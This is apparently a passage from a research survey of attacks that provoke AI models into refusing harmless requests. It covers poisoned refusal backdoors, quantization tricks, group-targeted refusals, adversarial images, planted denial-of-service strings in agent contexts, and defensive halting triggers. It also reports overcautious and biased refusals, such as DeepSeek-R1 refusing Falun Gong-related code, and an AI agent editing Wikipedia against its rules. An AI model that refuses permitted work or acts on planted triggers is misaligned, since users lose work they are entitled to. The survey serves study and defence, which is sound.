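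Shu and colleagues trained three sizes of OPT, an early open model family, on data that included refusals with reasons suited to each question. They then tested the models on about 15,000 instructions from another source. The models wrote new refusals for questions they had not seen in training. When asked which US state is the largest, one claimed to have no access to real-time information. When the researchers instead used the same stock apology in every poisoned example, the models gave fewer refusals with reasons as the share of poisoned examples rose, and the quality of their text suffered. Most of the published examples cite a limitation of an AI system, not harm, so a user might conclude that the model is weak rather than overcautious.

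Shu and colleagues also tested whether the attack damaged other abilities. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.36% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 25.39% for the clean model. But MMLU questions have four options, so both models did about as well as guessing, and the comparison can't show whether the attack destroys knowledge. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on the conversation test MT-Bench did not fall noticeably either. The results don't show whether a capable model could pick up the same habit without losing other abilities.

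### Refusals that wait for a trigger

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested refusal backdoors on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions paired with normal answers, and on instructions containing a trigger paired with a fixed refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests refused when the trigger was present.

| Type of trigger | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
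|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 94.5 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Topic phrase | 99.0 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| A year or similar plain text | 54.9 | 93.3 | 45.2 | 58.3 |
| Several alternative words | 89.9 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 95.9 |
| Words spread over the request | 82.2 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored models refused at most 3.5% of requests and usually less than 1%, so routine testing would miss the backdoor. The weakest trigger resembled text found in normal requests. Based on similar failures in another task, the researchers suspect that a number such as a year is not distinctive enough for a model to learn. That would hinder attackers, because common expressions make the least suspicious triggers. The suspected explanation does not account for Llama 2 13B, which learned the weakest trigger as well as any other.

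Poisoned refusals can also serve to build bias into a model, as in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025).

### Models that refuse only after compression

A published model can pass every test and still refuse requests once a user quantizes it. Quantizing rounds each of the model's parameters to one of a few allowed values, and people who run open models at home often do it to save memory. An attacker can exploit the rounding because many different parameter values round to the same one.

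Suppose quantization rounds each parameter to 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Every parameter between 0.1 and 0.3 then becomes 0.2. The attacker first trains the model to refuse harmless requests, then trains it to answer them again while keeping each parameter within its rounding interval. A parameter of 0.13 may move to 0.27 but not to 0.31. The finished model answers normally at full precision. When a user quantizes it, every parameter rounds to the same value as in the refusing model, so the refusals return.

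*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) introduced this attack and reached refusal rates of up to 39.1% on two small models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended it to GGUF, a popular file format for quantized models. Before the attack, Llama 3.1 8B refused 0.7% of harmless requests. After it, the model refused 1.5% at full precision and 21.7% to 29.3% once quantized. Both studies trained models on the refusals that Shu and colleagues had produced for AutoPoison.

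In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) raised the highest rate to 86%. Earlier versions had trained the model towards the refusal or towards the answer. Song and colleagues train it on the difference between the two. In the first stage, the main part of the loss is

max(0, 0.9 × L_refuse − 0.9 × L_answer + 20)

L_refuse is low when the model is likely to give the refusal, and L_answer is low when it is likely to give the answer. This part of the loss reaches zero only when L_answer exceeds L_refuse by about 22, so the training makes the answer less likely as well as making the refusal more likely. The second stage swaps the two terms and keeps the parameters within their intervals. Because the researchers use only intervals that hold for three common kinds of quantization, the attacker doesn't have to guess which of the three the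 user will choose.

This attacker controls the whole training process, which gives him far more power than adding a few examples to somebody else's data would. But he doesn't need to break into anything, because he can upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face and wait for people to download it. A user who sees the refusals may blame the quantization, which often makes a model somewhat worse anyway.

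*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) applies the same idea to pruning, in which the user shrinks a model by removing some of its parameters. *Watch your steps* (2025) tried to make refusals appear when the user fine-tunes the model. This worked with some training sets but not with Alpaca, a set of instructions with helpful answers, because training on such answers directly counteracts the planted tendency to refuse.

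### Undoing the damage

Someone who finds planted text in a template or a document collection can delete it, and the refusals stop with the next request. Poisoned training changes the model's parameters, so the refusals continue for every user until the developer either restores an earlier version or finds and removes the poisoned examples and retrains the model. In the quantization attack, a user with enough memory can avoid the refusals by running the model at full precision.

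Refusal backdoors seem hard for a developer to suppress without starting again. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that they resisted two suppression methods more strongly than other backdoors did. It suggests this is probably because planted refusals use the same internal machinery as legitimate ones, so weakening one also weakens the other. More safety training is not a reliable remedy either. *BackdoorLLM* cites work by Anthropic in which other kinds of backdoor survived it.

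Poisoning therefore does more lasting harm, but planting text is more practical for most people. The restaurant owner can post a review tonight, but to poison the model behind the review site, he would have to reach its training data months in advance. Plain poisoning would also block answers about every restaurant, including favourable ones about his own.

### Getting examples into a real training set

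The difficulty of poisoning a model depends on how many examples the attacker needs. An attacker who must poison 1% of the training data needs 10,000 examples in a set of a million, and more as the set grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that the share of poisoned examples may matter less than their number. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a backdoor from poisoned examples mixed into different amounts of clean data. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference.

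That backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to refusals. It seems more likely to hold for refusal backdoors than for plain poisoning. Clean examples lack the trigger, so they contradict only plain poisoning, where the poisoned examples refuse the same kinds of request that the clean ones answer. The failure with Alpaca fits this explanation. Training the same model on refusals with and without a trigger, in clean sets of different sizes, would test this.

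An attacker might add harmful examples to crowdsourced training data. Shu and colleagues note that some projects let volunteers sign up anonymously, and that about 10,000 conversations can be enough to train a useful assistant. One per cent of that is 100 conversations, which one volunteer could write in a few evenings. The attacker would not need an insider or a dishonest fine-tuning service, two of the routes that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

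A developer who looked for such examples would have a fair chance of finding them, because a refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly is easy to recognise once someone reads it. GPT-4 gave AutoPoison's refusals an average of 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.1 for clean answers, although the clean scores varied widely. A backdoor with few examples would be harder to find from average scores.

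The evidence for this route comes from experiments in which the researchers poisoned the data or the model themselves. These studies show what the poison does once it is in place, but not how often such poisoning happens in practice. A real case could also be hard to recognise, because a model that refuses too much looks like the product of clumsy safety training. Its developer might correct the behaviour in the next version without investigating the cause.

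## Refusals aimed at a competitor or a group of people

A developer will soon notice if a model refuses everybody. An attacker may instead make it refuse only certain people, or only questions about one political party, school or company. This blocks far fewer requests, so the overall refusal rate barely changes, but it repeatedly shuts out the same people.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, 2% of them from one group of users, and an attacker gets it to refuse 80% of that group's requests. If it would otherwise have answered them all, the overall refusal rate rises by

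0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. An operator who sees the rate go from 3.0% to 4.6% may blame the latest update, since Jordan's six models differed by much more than that on the same prompts. For the group, four requests in five fail. A separate rate for each group would expose the problem, but many operators don't record their users' ethnicity or politics, and those who do would have to think of checking the right group.

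### Training a model to refuse one group

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* tests a poisoning attack of this kind. The attacker trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how an existing model behaves, and offers it for download on a site such as Hugging Face. Developers like adapters because training one takes far less compute than training the whole model.

The researchers targeted men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. GPT-4o wrote harmless requests about each target, paired with apologetic refusals. For men and the Democratic Party, it also rewrote the requests to be about other genders or parties and answered them helpfully. This contrast teaches the model to refuse based on the target rather than the subject. The training set in the main experiment contained 8,500 ordinary instructions with answers, 1,200 attack examples and 300 justified refusals, which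 kept the model safe in other respects.

The table gives the percentage of requests refused, based on 100 test requests per target. The last column is for requests on other topics.

| Target | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 91 | 93 | 93 | 2 |
| Men | 87 | 88 | 88 | 3 |
| Gamers | 88 | 90 | 90 | 2 |
| Lawyers | 85 | 88 | 91 | 1 |

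A refusal to discuss the Democratic Party affects anyone who asks about it. Refusals aimed at gamers or lawyers are supposed to depend on who is asking, but the model can identify these people only by what they write. The lawyers' training requests were about legal matters, so the model probably learned to refuse legal questions and would probably still give a lawyer a recipe.

With 2% of the training data poisoned, Llama 2 7B still refused 68% of the targeted requests, and Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72%. A narrower target requires even less poisoned data. To block only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, the researchers poisoned 0.2% of the data, or 20 examples out of 10,000. Llama 2 7B then refused 73% of such questions, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 76%. A whole group comes up in many more contexts, and the attacker needs examples for many of them, so a company would find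 it easier to block questions about one rival product.

These rates may be higher than an attacker would get by poisoning someone else's training data, because the researchers trained for 100 passes over the data in the main experiment, while developers often stop after a few.

The attack also works in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. When one participant in ten poisoned its data, the shared model refused 59% of the targeted requests. This rose to 66% when the participant also changed its training to give the targeted examples more weight. A competitor who took part in such a project would have the motive and the access to do this.

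### From a refusal to a rejected applicant

Selective refusals can do more harm when a product gives the model information about who the user is. ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot, collects patients' ethnicity at the start. The researchers poisoned an adapter, then trained it further on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges, as a developer would. With 1% of the original data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of 100 medical questions from patients listed as South Asian, and very few of the same questions from other patients. At the same level of poisoning in nine other uses, including education and marketing, refusals reached 40% for the targeted ethnicity and stayed below 10% for others.

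Further training on clean data weakens the refusals but does not remove them. After 150 passes over 1,000 examples about cricket, Llama 2 7B still refused 19% to 27% of requests, depending on the target.

In another test, a model screened job applications by summarising each CV and then judging from the summary whether the applicant suited the job. The poisoned examples taught the model, Llama 2 13B, to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. A refusal lists no qualifications, so the applicant scored badly. With 1% of the data poisoned, the system rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford applicants, but only 2% when the same CVs named another university. The recruiter would see a low score and the applicant would get a rejection letter, but neither would know that the model had refused to summarise the CV.

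This harm depends partly on how the screening system handles a missing summary. Cohen advises treating a scanner's refusal as a null result, and a recruiter's software could do the same by passing the CV to a person. The attack would then delay Stanford graduates' applications instead of causing them to be rejected.

### Why the detectors missed it

The researchers tried several existing defences against poisoning. One was PEFTGuard, a classifier that examines an adapter's parameters. It caught adapters poisoned for other purposes but flagged none of the ten poisoned to cause refusals, even though the researchers had added refusal-poisoned adapters with different targets to its training data.

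Discarding the half of the training examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicted worst, removed 48% of the poisoned examples, which is no better than chance. In federated learning, four defences meant to limit or remove suspicious updates left the rate of refusals about the Democratic Party at 91% to 97%.

Another detector looks for unusual neuron activity while the model responds. Its accuracy was at least 98% on conventional backdoors but only 5% to 13% on the refusals. On an even mix of normal and poisoned prompts, 5% accuracy would be far worse than guessing, so the figure is probably the share of refused prompts that the detector caught. The detector was trained on refusals about men and tested on refusals about the Democratic Party. This shows that it could not generalise from one target to another, and a defender who guessed the right target might do better.

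The researchers' explanation is that a model with safety training already knows how to refuse, so the attacker has to change little. They calculate how far its responses must shift. If the original model refuses a request with probability p and the attacker wants probability α, the smallest possible shift is

D = α × ln(α / p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the model refuses a question 2% of the time and the attacker wants to raise that to 90%, D is about 3.2. If he instead wants the model to repeat, 90% of the time, a false claim that it originally made once in 10,000 responses, D is about 8.0.

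The argument holds only if the model was already more likely to refuse than to make the false claim, which is plausible for most models with safety training. D also measures changes in the responses, while PEFTGuard inspects parameters. To connect the two, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the same 100 prompts, once to refuse them and once to give unfamiliar answers. Teaching it to refuse required smaller parameter changes.

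### Pictures that only a rival's model refuses

A company could also sabotage a competitor without tampering with its training data. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI provider that posts slightly altered pictures online. A competing model refuses harmless questions about these pictures, while the provider's own model answers them normally. The stated motive is to frustrate the competitor's users and attract them to the provider's model.

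The attacker, who needs the competing model's parameters, prepares a set of questions that users might ask about the picture. He then looks for a change δ to the picture that makes the model likely to write a stock refusal R in response to any question q in the set. He minimises the loss

L(δ) = −Σ log P(R | picture + δ, q)

where the sum runs over the questions. In each round he calculates the gradient g of this loss for a few of the questions and updates δ:

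δ ← clip(δ − step × sign(g))

The clipping keeps every colour value within 8 steps of the original, which makes the change nearly invisible.

Shao and colleagues tested the attack on four open models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When the attacker knew the exact question, the models refused 93% of the time on average. With 50 general questions written by GPT-4, the rate was 88%. The models also refused an average of 86% of questions unrelated to the pictures, so the attack can continue to work after a user changes the subject in a conversation that still contains the picture.

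Pictures tuned on one model hardly affected the others. The highest refusal rate Shao and colleagues single out is 8%, on Qwen-VL-Chat. When they tuned pictures on three models at once, those three refused 80% to 90% of the time and the fourth never refused, but this test used only ten pictures.

The countermeasures reduced the model's accuracy. The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5 on a standard set of questions about pictures.

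| Countermeasure | Altered pictures refused | Correct answers on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90 | 92 |
| Adding random noise | almost 0 | about 80 |
| Cleaning with an image generator, one step | below 20 | 82 |
| Cleaning with an image generator, two steps | almost 0 | 78 |

Retraining the model on altered pictures also lowered its accuracy, and it still refused about 60% of such pictures. That test used only 50 training pictures, and a larger set might work better.

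The attack has a serious flaw as a business plan. The pictures don't transfer between models, which protects the provider's own model but also means the provider can't tune them on an open model and use them against a closed one. The largest commercial rivals mostly keep their parameters secret. Making a picture that works for general questions also took about 46 minutes on a graphics processor, so a million would take some 760,000 hours, and users of the competing model would still have to come across them.

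The closest recent work is the attack on image filters by Shi and colleagues, whose pictures also failed on filters other than the one they were tuned for. However, newer image-reading models refuse more readily in some circumstances. When *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) attached a blank picture to harmless prompts that looked suspicious, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, but it stayed at 2% on neutral prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such increase on the suspicious-looking prompts. Anyone who tests altered pictures on current models therefore has to compare them with unaltered pictures, because someone who compares them only with text could mistake the effect of attaching any picture for an attack.

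### Unequal refusals without an attacker

Models may treat groups unequally even if nobody has sabotaged them. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user introduced himself as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the Black user than the White user, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean user. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

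Almost 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías attribute these to safety measures that react to the stated identity, but asking for the rest is also a natural response to half a sentence. The results are good evidence that one word in the introduction changed the service a user got, but weaker evidence that safety training was the reason.

Haq and Saldías also report that refusals nearly disappeared when the user wrote in African American English without stating his race. Evasions fell from 630 to 116. However, standard English without an introduction produced 95, so leaving out the introduction seems to account for most of the drop.

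*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity, and even with the sports team they supported. The more conservative a team's fans were, the more the model treated the user like a conservative.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gives a real example of an average refusal rate hiding a gap between groups. It had models answer a survey about abortion stigma in the role of 627 invented people. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8% to 10% of them in each of three runs. The share for whom it refused at least once was 8.1% among White people and 75.0% among those whose race was given as "Other". No other model in the test refused.

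Refusals can also depend on the people a request is about. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. *VISTA* (2026) asked models about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the person was Asian and 35.4% when the person was Black, while GPT-4o mini refused less than 2% of the time for every group. These gaps vary so much between models that one model's results don't reliably predict another's.

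### DeepSeek and Falun Gong

The clearest case in a prominent model involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied whom the code was for, as described in its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). R1 refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. An earlier round of CrowdStrike's tests found a refusal rate of 61% for requests on behalf of Islamic State, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries*.

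R1 writes out its reasoning, so CrowdStrike could see that the model often drafted a detailed plan for the Falun Gong code before replying with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the published model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, which means the refusals came from the model itself.

Some users got a worse answer instead of a refusal. R1's code had serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt named no group or place, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Users who are refused at least know to look elsewhere, while flawed code may go into service.

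CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the model may have learned negative associations with these groups as a side effect. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the flawed code as an AI incident in *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) but calls the intent speculative. None of these explanations involves an outsider, so the Falun Gong refusals don't count as provoked, though the effect on the people refused is the same.

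### Whether anyone has done this in practice

The experiments above and the available reports on planted prompts include no confirmed case of someone provoking refusals to sabotage a competitor or a group of people. The restaurant owner who hides his bad reviews is still a hypothetical example.

People plant text for AI systems on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected prompts on 11,700 pages. Some aimed to disrupt AI systems or manipulate reputations, and the intended targets included customer-support agents and hiring software. A competitor could share these aims. But in tests on 13 models, even the smaller models obeyed such prompts at most 8% of the time.

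Security companies have reported similar findings. Palo Alto Networks found prompts on live sites whose aims included denial of service and search manipulation to promote a fake betting site. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also includes attempts at denial of service. Google found that some planted prompts were harmless pranks. These reports show that people try to disrupt AI systems, but not that they provoke refusals to hurt a particular rival or group.

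The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Forcepoint searched for stock phrases that introduce injected instructions, so its search would miss a fabricated risk context, which contains no instruction. A scan of web pages would also miss a poisoned adapter. Victims may not realise that anything has happened, as with the rejected Stanford graduates.

Finding the cause of selective refusals can be hard even with full access to the model. CrowdStrike had the complete DeepSeek-R1 model, its written reasoning and its responses to 30,250 prompts, but could only suggest possible explanations for its behaviour.

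## Tests and reports from agents and shared workspaces

A refusal usually disrupts more work for an agent's user than for someone who asked a single question. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent opens 40 files. A stranger who once contributed to the project has planted a passage in one of them that makes the model refuse, so the agent abandons the whole repair when it reads that file. If the passage stays in the conversation, the agent also refuses the developer's next request. A colleague's agent that opens the file later may also refuse.

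### AgentDojo's denial-of-service tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 97 tasks involving e-mail, calendars, Slack messages, travel bookings and bank accounts. It pairs them with errands an attacker might want done, such as forwarding a security code, to make 629 test cases. The attacker's text sits in an e-mail, web page or file that the agent reads while doing the user's task. A short program then checks the agent's answer and the state of the mailbox or account to see whether the agent did the work. This avoids using an LLM judge, which the planted text might also mislead.

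Utility under attack measures denial of service as the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. In the main attack, the attacker plants text written as a message from the user, with instructions to do the attacker's task first and then return to the original one. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without planted text and scored 50.1% under this attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78.2% to 51.2%, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at about 34%.

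In a smaller experiment, the researchers planted texts that were only supposed to make the agent stop:

- a simple request to stop
- swear words
- a request to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out
- a request to send an offensive e-mail
- a warning that the text contains illegal content and could lead to a felony charge

The offensive e-mail uses the same idea as MutedRAG, which is to give the model a new request that it should refuse. The felony warning is an early example of a fabricated risk context. None of the five derailed the agent more often than the errand message did.

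This doesn't establish that refusals are hard to provoke in agents. The score counts an agent as failing if it runs the attacker's errand, even if it also finishes the user's task, which favours the errand message in the comparison. The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that refused from one that got confused. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The results suggest that an agent can ignore a lot of planted text. GPT-4o failed 31% of its tasks with nothing planted, and 31% to 33% when the planted instruction was worded in three cruder ways.

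### Guards that end the whole task

One of the defences in AgentDojo made denial of service worse. A classifier checked everything the agent's tools returned and stopped the agent if it detected a prompt injection. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 21.1% of tasks with this detector and 50.0% without it. An attacker who just wants to stop the work can therefore plant any text that the detector will flag as an injection.

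Some newer guards have the same weakness. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a model that inspects each page a web agent sees before the agent may act on it. If e is the current state of the web environment and a is the action the agent proposes, the next state is

T(e, a) if g = 1 or h = 1

END otherwise

T(e, a) is the result of carrying out the action. The guard sets g to 1 if it approves the action, and h is 1 if a person overrides a rejection. When nobody is watching, h is always 0, and because the guard fails closed, one rejected page ends the task.

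False alarms add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly rejects 1% of harmless pages and an agent has to read 50, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

assuming that the errors are independent. *WARD* (2026) reports that many guards flag tutorials and support pages because these contain language that resembles instructions, so false alarms would be more frequent on some sites than on others.

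An agent without a separate guard may also end the task. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), safety guidelines in the system prompt made two browser agents much better at rejecting planted instructions, and the agents terminated tasks they judged potentially harmful. This protects a user whose agent was about to leak private data. But if the user only wanted a summary of the page, the agent should have ignored the instruction and carried on.

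### Refusals that stay in the conversation

An LLM doesn't remember earlier turns by itself, so the software around it usually resends the whole conversation with each request, including the files and web pages the agent has read. If a passage triggered the safety filter once, the filter will therefore process it again on the next turn, even if the user has changed the subject.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of its developer documentation, warns that after a filter interrupts a response from Claude 4 or a later model, refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the refusal, or clears the conversation. The software receives "refusal" as the stop reason, a label that records why the response ended. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle.

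Clearing the conversation is more disruptive for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may lose hours of work. It also leaves the planted passage in the shared file, so if the coding agent restarts and opens the same 40 files, it will probably stop again.

The developer may not notice the problem at first. A refusal by the filter has the same success status code as a normal answer, so a monitor that counts errors misses it. Batch results also list refused requests as succeeded. Refusals that the model writes itself are even harder to count, because they arrive as ordinary text without the special stop reason that marks a filter refusal. Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately and to retry refused requests on another Claude model. Retrying could help if only the first model's filter reacts to the passage. It would help less against a fabricated risk context, since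 TabooRAG's documents worked on models from several developers.

### A test string that anyone could plant

Developers whose software handles refusals need a way to test that code, preferably without writing a dangerous request. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation contained a fixed string for this purpose, and any prompt that included it was supposed to produce a refusal.

Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an attacker could also use the string to stop Claude's response by getting it into the text Claude read. He lists support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats among the places to plant it. If the software saved the conversation and resent it with each request, one copy of the string could block every later request until somebody removed it. The attacker didn't need the thousands of queries used in Shafran and colleagues' search, and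 didn't have to invent a danger.

Frichette also describes less obvious uses of the string. A customer of a service that checks its users' activity with Claude could put the string in his messages to stop the check from finishing. He would get away with it if the service failed open, meaning that it allowed activity it couldn't check. An attacker could also use the string to find out which company's model a product used, since only Claude responded to it. Malware authors used the string too.

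Frichette blames software that passes strangers' text to the model without precautions, and doesn't consider this a vulnerability in Claude itself. A commenter in a forum thread on *Blocking Claude* suggested that Anthropic could ignore the string when it arrived in a tool's output and accept it only in a developer's own prompt. That would have kept the test useful and stopped most of the attacks.

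According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers refusals. The 13 May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation no longer contains the string. The patch removed an unusually reliable trigger, but the filters still interrupt responses, and refusals still persist until the software resets the conversation.

### The agent that stopped on Wikipedia

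The best-documented use of the string against an agent took place on Wikipedia in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an account of that name created articles about AI safety and forecasting. When volunteers noticed that the text looked machine-written, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Claude. An editor posted the string on its talk page, where editors leave public messages for an account, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account.

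*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes what happened on the operator's side. The agent ran on a schedule, and every run that fetched the talk page stopped without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving. The operator therefore took away its Wikipedia task, but the runs still failed, probably because the string was already in the saved conversation. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the saved conversation and changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model.

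When an editor posted the string again some days later, the agent kept working and posted a complaint that called the string "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate". Administrators then revoked its talk page access. A later post, *The Interrogation* (2026), mentions both attempts and claims that the string doesn't affect the agent's responses, but omits the twelve-hour failure.

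Both blog posts are machine-written, so their details need support from another source. The Wikipedian confirms that the first attempt worked and the second didn't, and reports that an editor found evidence in the public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. This supports the posts' main points but not the twelve-hour figure.

The agent's work was not legitimate under Wikipedia's rules, which require approval for bots and prohibit using AI to write new articles from scratch. The block was called fair even on the agent's own blog. But the string was not specific to this agent, so it would also have stopped a researcher's Claude-based assistant that fetched the same talk page to study the dispute.

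### Triggers planted against hostile agents

Some security researchers plant text meant to stop AI agents from breaking into computers. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), the defender hides text in places such as web page comments, unused settings and log files, where it shouldn't disturb human users. An attacking agent reads this text as it explores the network. The researchers observed that a defender can disrupt or halt an attack by triggering the safety features of the agent's model.

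Their full set of 15 techniques protected all 11 machines in the test, which were practice targets from hacking contests. Most of the techniques do something other than provoke refusals, such as sending the agent into endless loops or luring it to worthless files, so the 100% is not a refusal rate. The researchers also consider it useful to delay or detect an agent. They assume that no person steps in when the agent gets stuck. The agents' models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which are now old.

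*Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces such defences to late 2024, when several groups planted prompt injections to expose or sabotage attacking agents. It notes that developers increasingly train models and build agent software to resist prompt injection, which weakens these defences as well as the attacks they imitate.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) measures halting directly, and its current version covers newer models. Its benchmark, KillBench, gives web agents 550 malicious tasks, such as collecting personal data, and places a trigger on the second page each agent visits. The agents run on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. Some have a system prompt telling them to ignore stop signals, and some read screenshots as well as text. Another runs on a version of Qwen without its safety training.

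The researchers compare four kinds of trigger:

- a direct instruction to halt
- a string of tokens tuned on one model to cause refusals
- a legal notice that cites real computer-crime laws and treats automated access as not permitted
- AutoGuard, a hidden text that should lead the model to conclude for itself that its task is illegitimate

Like TabooRAG, AutoGuard relies on the model's own judgement. An algorithm selects the text by trying variants on models that are not in the final test.

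Agents sometimes refuse a malicious task before they reach the trigger, and the main score corrects for this:

conditional halt rate = K / (1 − I)

K is the share of runs in which the agent stops as soon as it meets the trigger, and I is the share in which it refuses earlier. If the agent refuses at the start in 40 of 100 runs and stops at the trigger in 30, K is 30%, but the conditional rate is 50% because only 60 runs reach the trigger.

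Lee and colleagues also put the triggers in front of agents doing 250 harmless tasks. They calculate what a trigger costs legitimate users as

cost per kill = (B₀ − B₁) / K

where B₀ is the success rate on harmless tasks without the trigger and B₁ is the rate with it. Suppose the trigger in the example lowers success from 60% to 36%. The cost is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, so each percentage point of malicious runs it stops costs 0.8 points of successful harmless work.

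Halting was unreliable and depended strongly on the model. All four triggers also halted harmless agents. That is a serious fault for a defender, but someone who wants to stop legitimate work doesn't need a selective trigger. The results on harmless tasks are therefore the most direct evidence here that planted text can disrupt legitimate agents on recent models. In KillBench, any agent that gets past the first page reads the trigger. Rates would be lower on the open web, where an agent might never visit the right page or its software might remove the text.

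KillBench and AgentDojo test one agent at a time, so neither measures what happens when an agent copies a planted passage into a message or shared note that other agents read.

### Site owners who turn AI readers away

In *Blocking Claude*, a blogger who goes by Aphyr describes putting Anthropic's test string on every page of a personal website because of a flood of AI-generated spam. When a user asked Claude about one of these pages, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. The method had limits because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, and in Aphyr's tests the string worked only when formatted as computer code.

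A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude from working with his code repositories. Aphyr thought it probably would and was inclined to try it. Neither of them described a case in which a repository had actually stopped someone's agent.

An owner can argue that nobody is entitled to have a machine read his site. The usual way to refuse is robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, but Cloudflare points out that compliance is voluntary under the standard. A trigger works without the visitor's cooperation, and people can still read the site. In this case, the owner used a string that Anthropic had published. As a protest, the trigger also puts pressure on the company whose product stops working.

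The user has done nothing wrong and may only want Claude to translate a public page. She loses the whole conversation, which may contain an afternoon of unrelated work. She sees a notice citing a safety problem in her chat, with no mention of the site owner's objection to AI. If the owner had used robots.txt instead, she would have lost access only to that page.

The trigger also does a poor job of addressing the owner's complaint. It works only when Claude reads the page, so it doesn't stop a program that copies pages for later training, or a spammer who uses another company's model. It is most likely to affect people who ask Claude about the site. Anthropic offers owners settings to block its three robots, which collect training data, support search and fetch pages at a user's request, and has separate guidance on browsers that Claude operates for users. An owner who trusts Anthropic to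 respect these settings can block Claude without ending anyone's conversation, but the settings don't bind other developers.

Summarising or translating a blog post is harmless, so these refusals count as provoked even if the blog's owner was entitled to cause them. The owner has a good case for withholding the page, but a much weaker one for stopping the rest of the user's work. The case is weaker still in a shared repository, because although a maintainer may reasonably ban AI-written contributions, a trigger in the files would also stop a company from using an agent to check the code for security flaws before installing it.

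Since the string no longer works, site owners could try a notice like the legal one in KillBench. A truthful notice that the site doesn't allow AI agents is more honest than a hidden trigger, because the user can find out why her agent stopped. If the agent skips that page and finishes the rest of the task, the owner gets what he asked for and the user loses little.

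## Refusal triggers found in real malware

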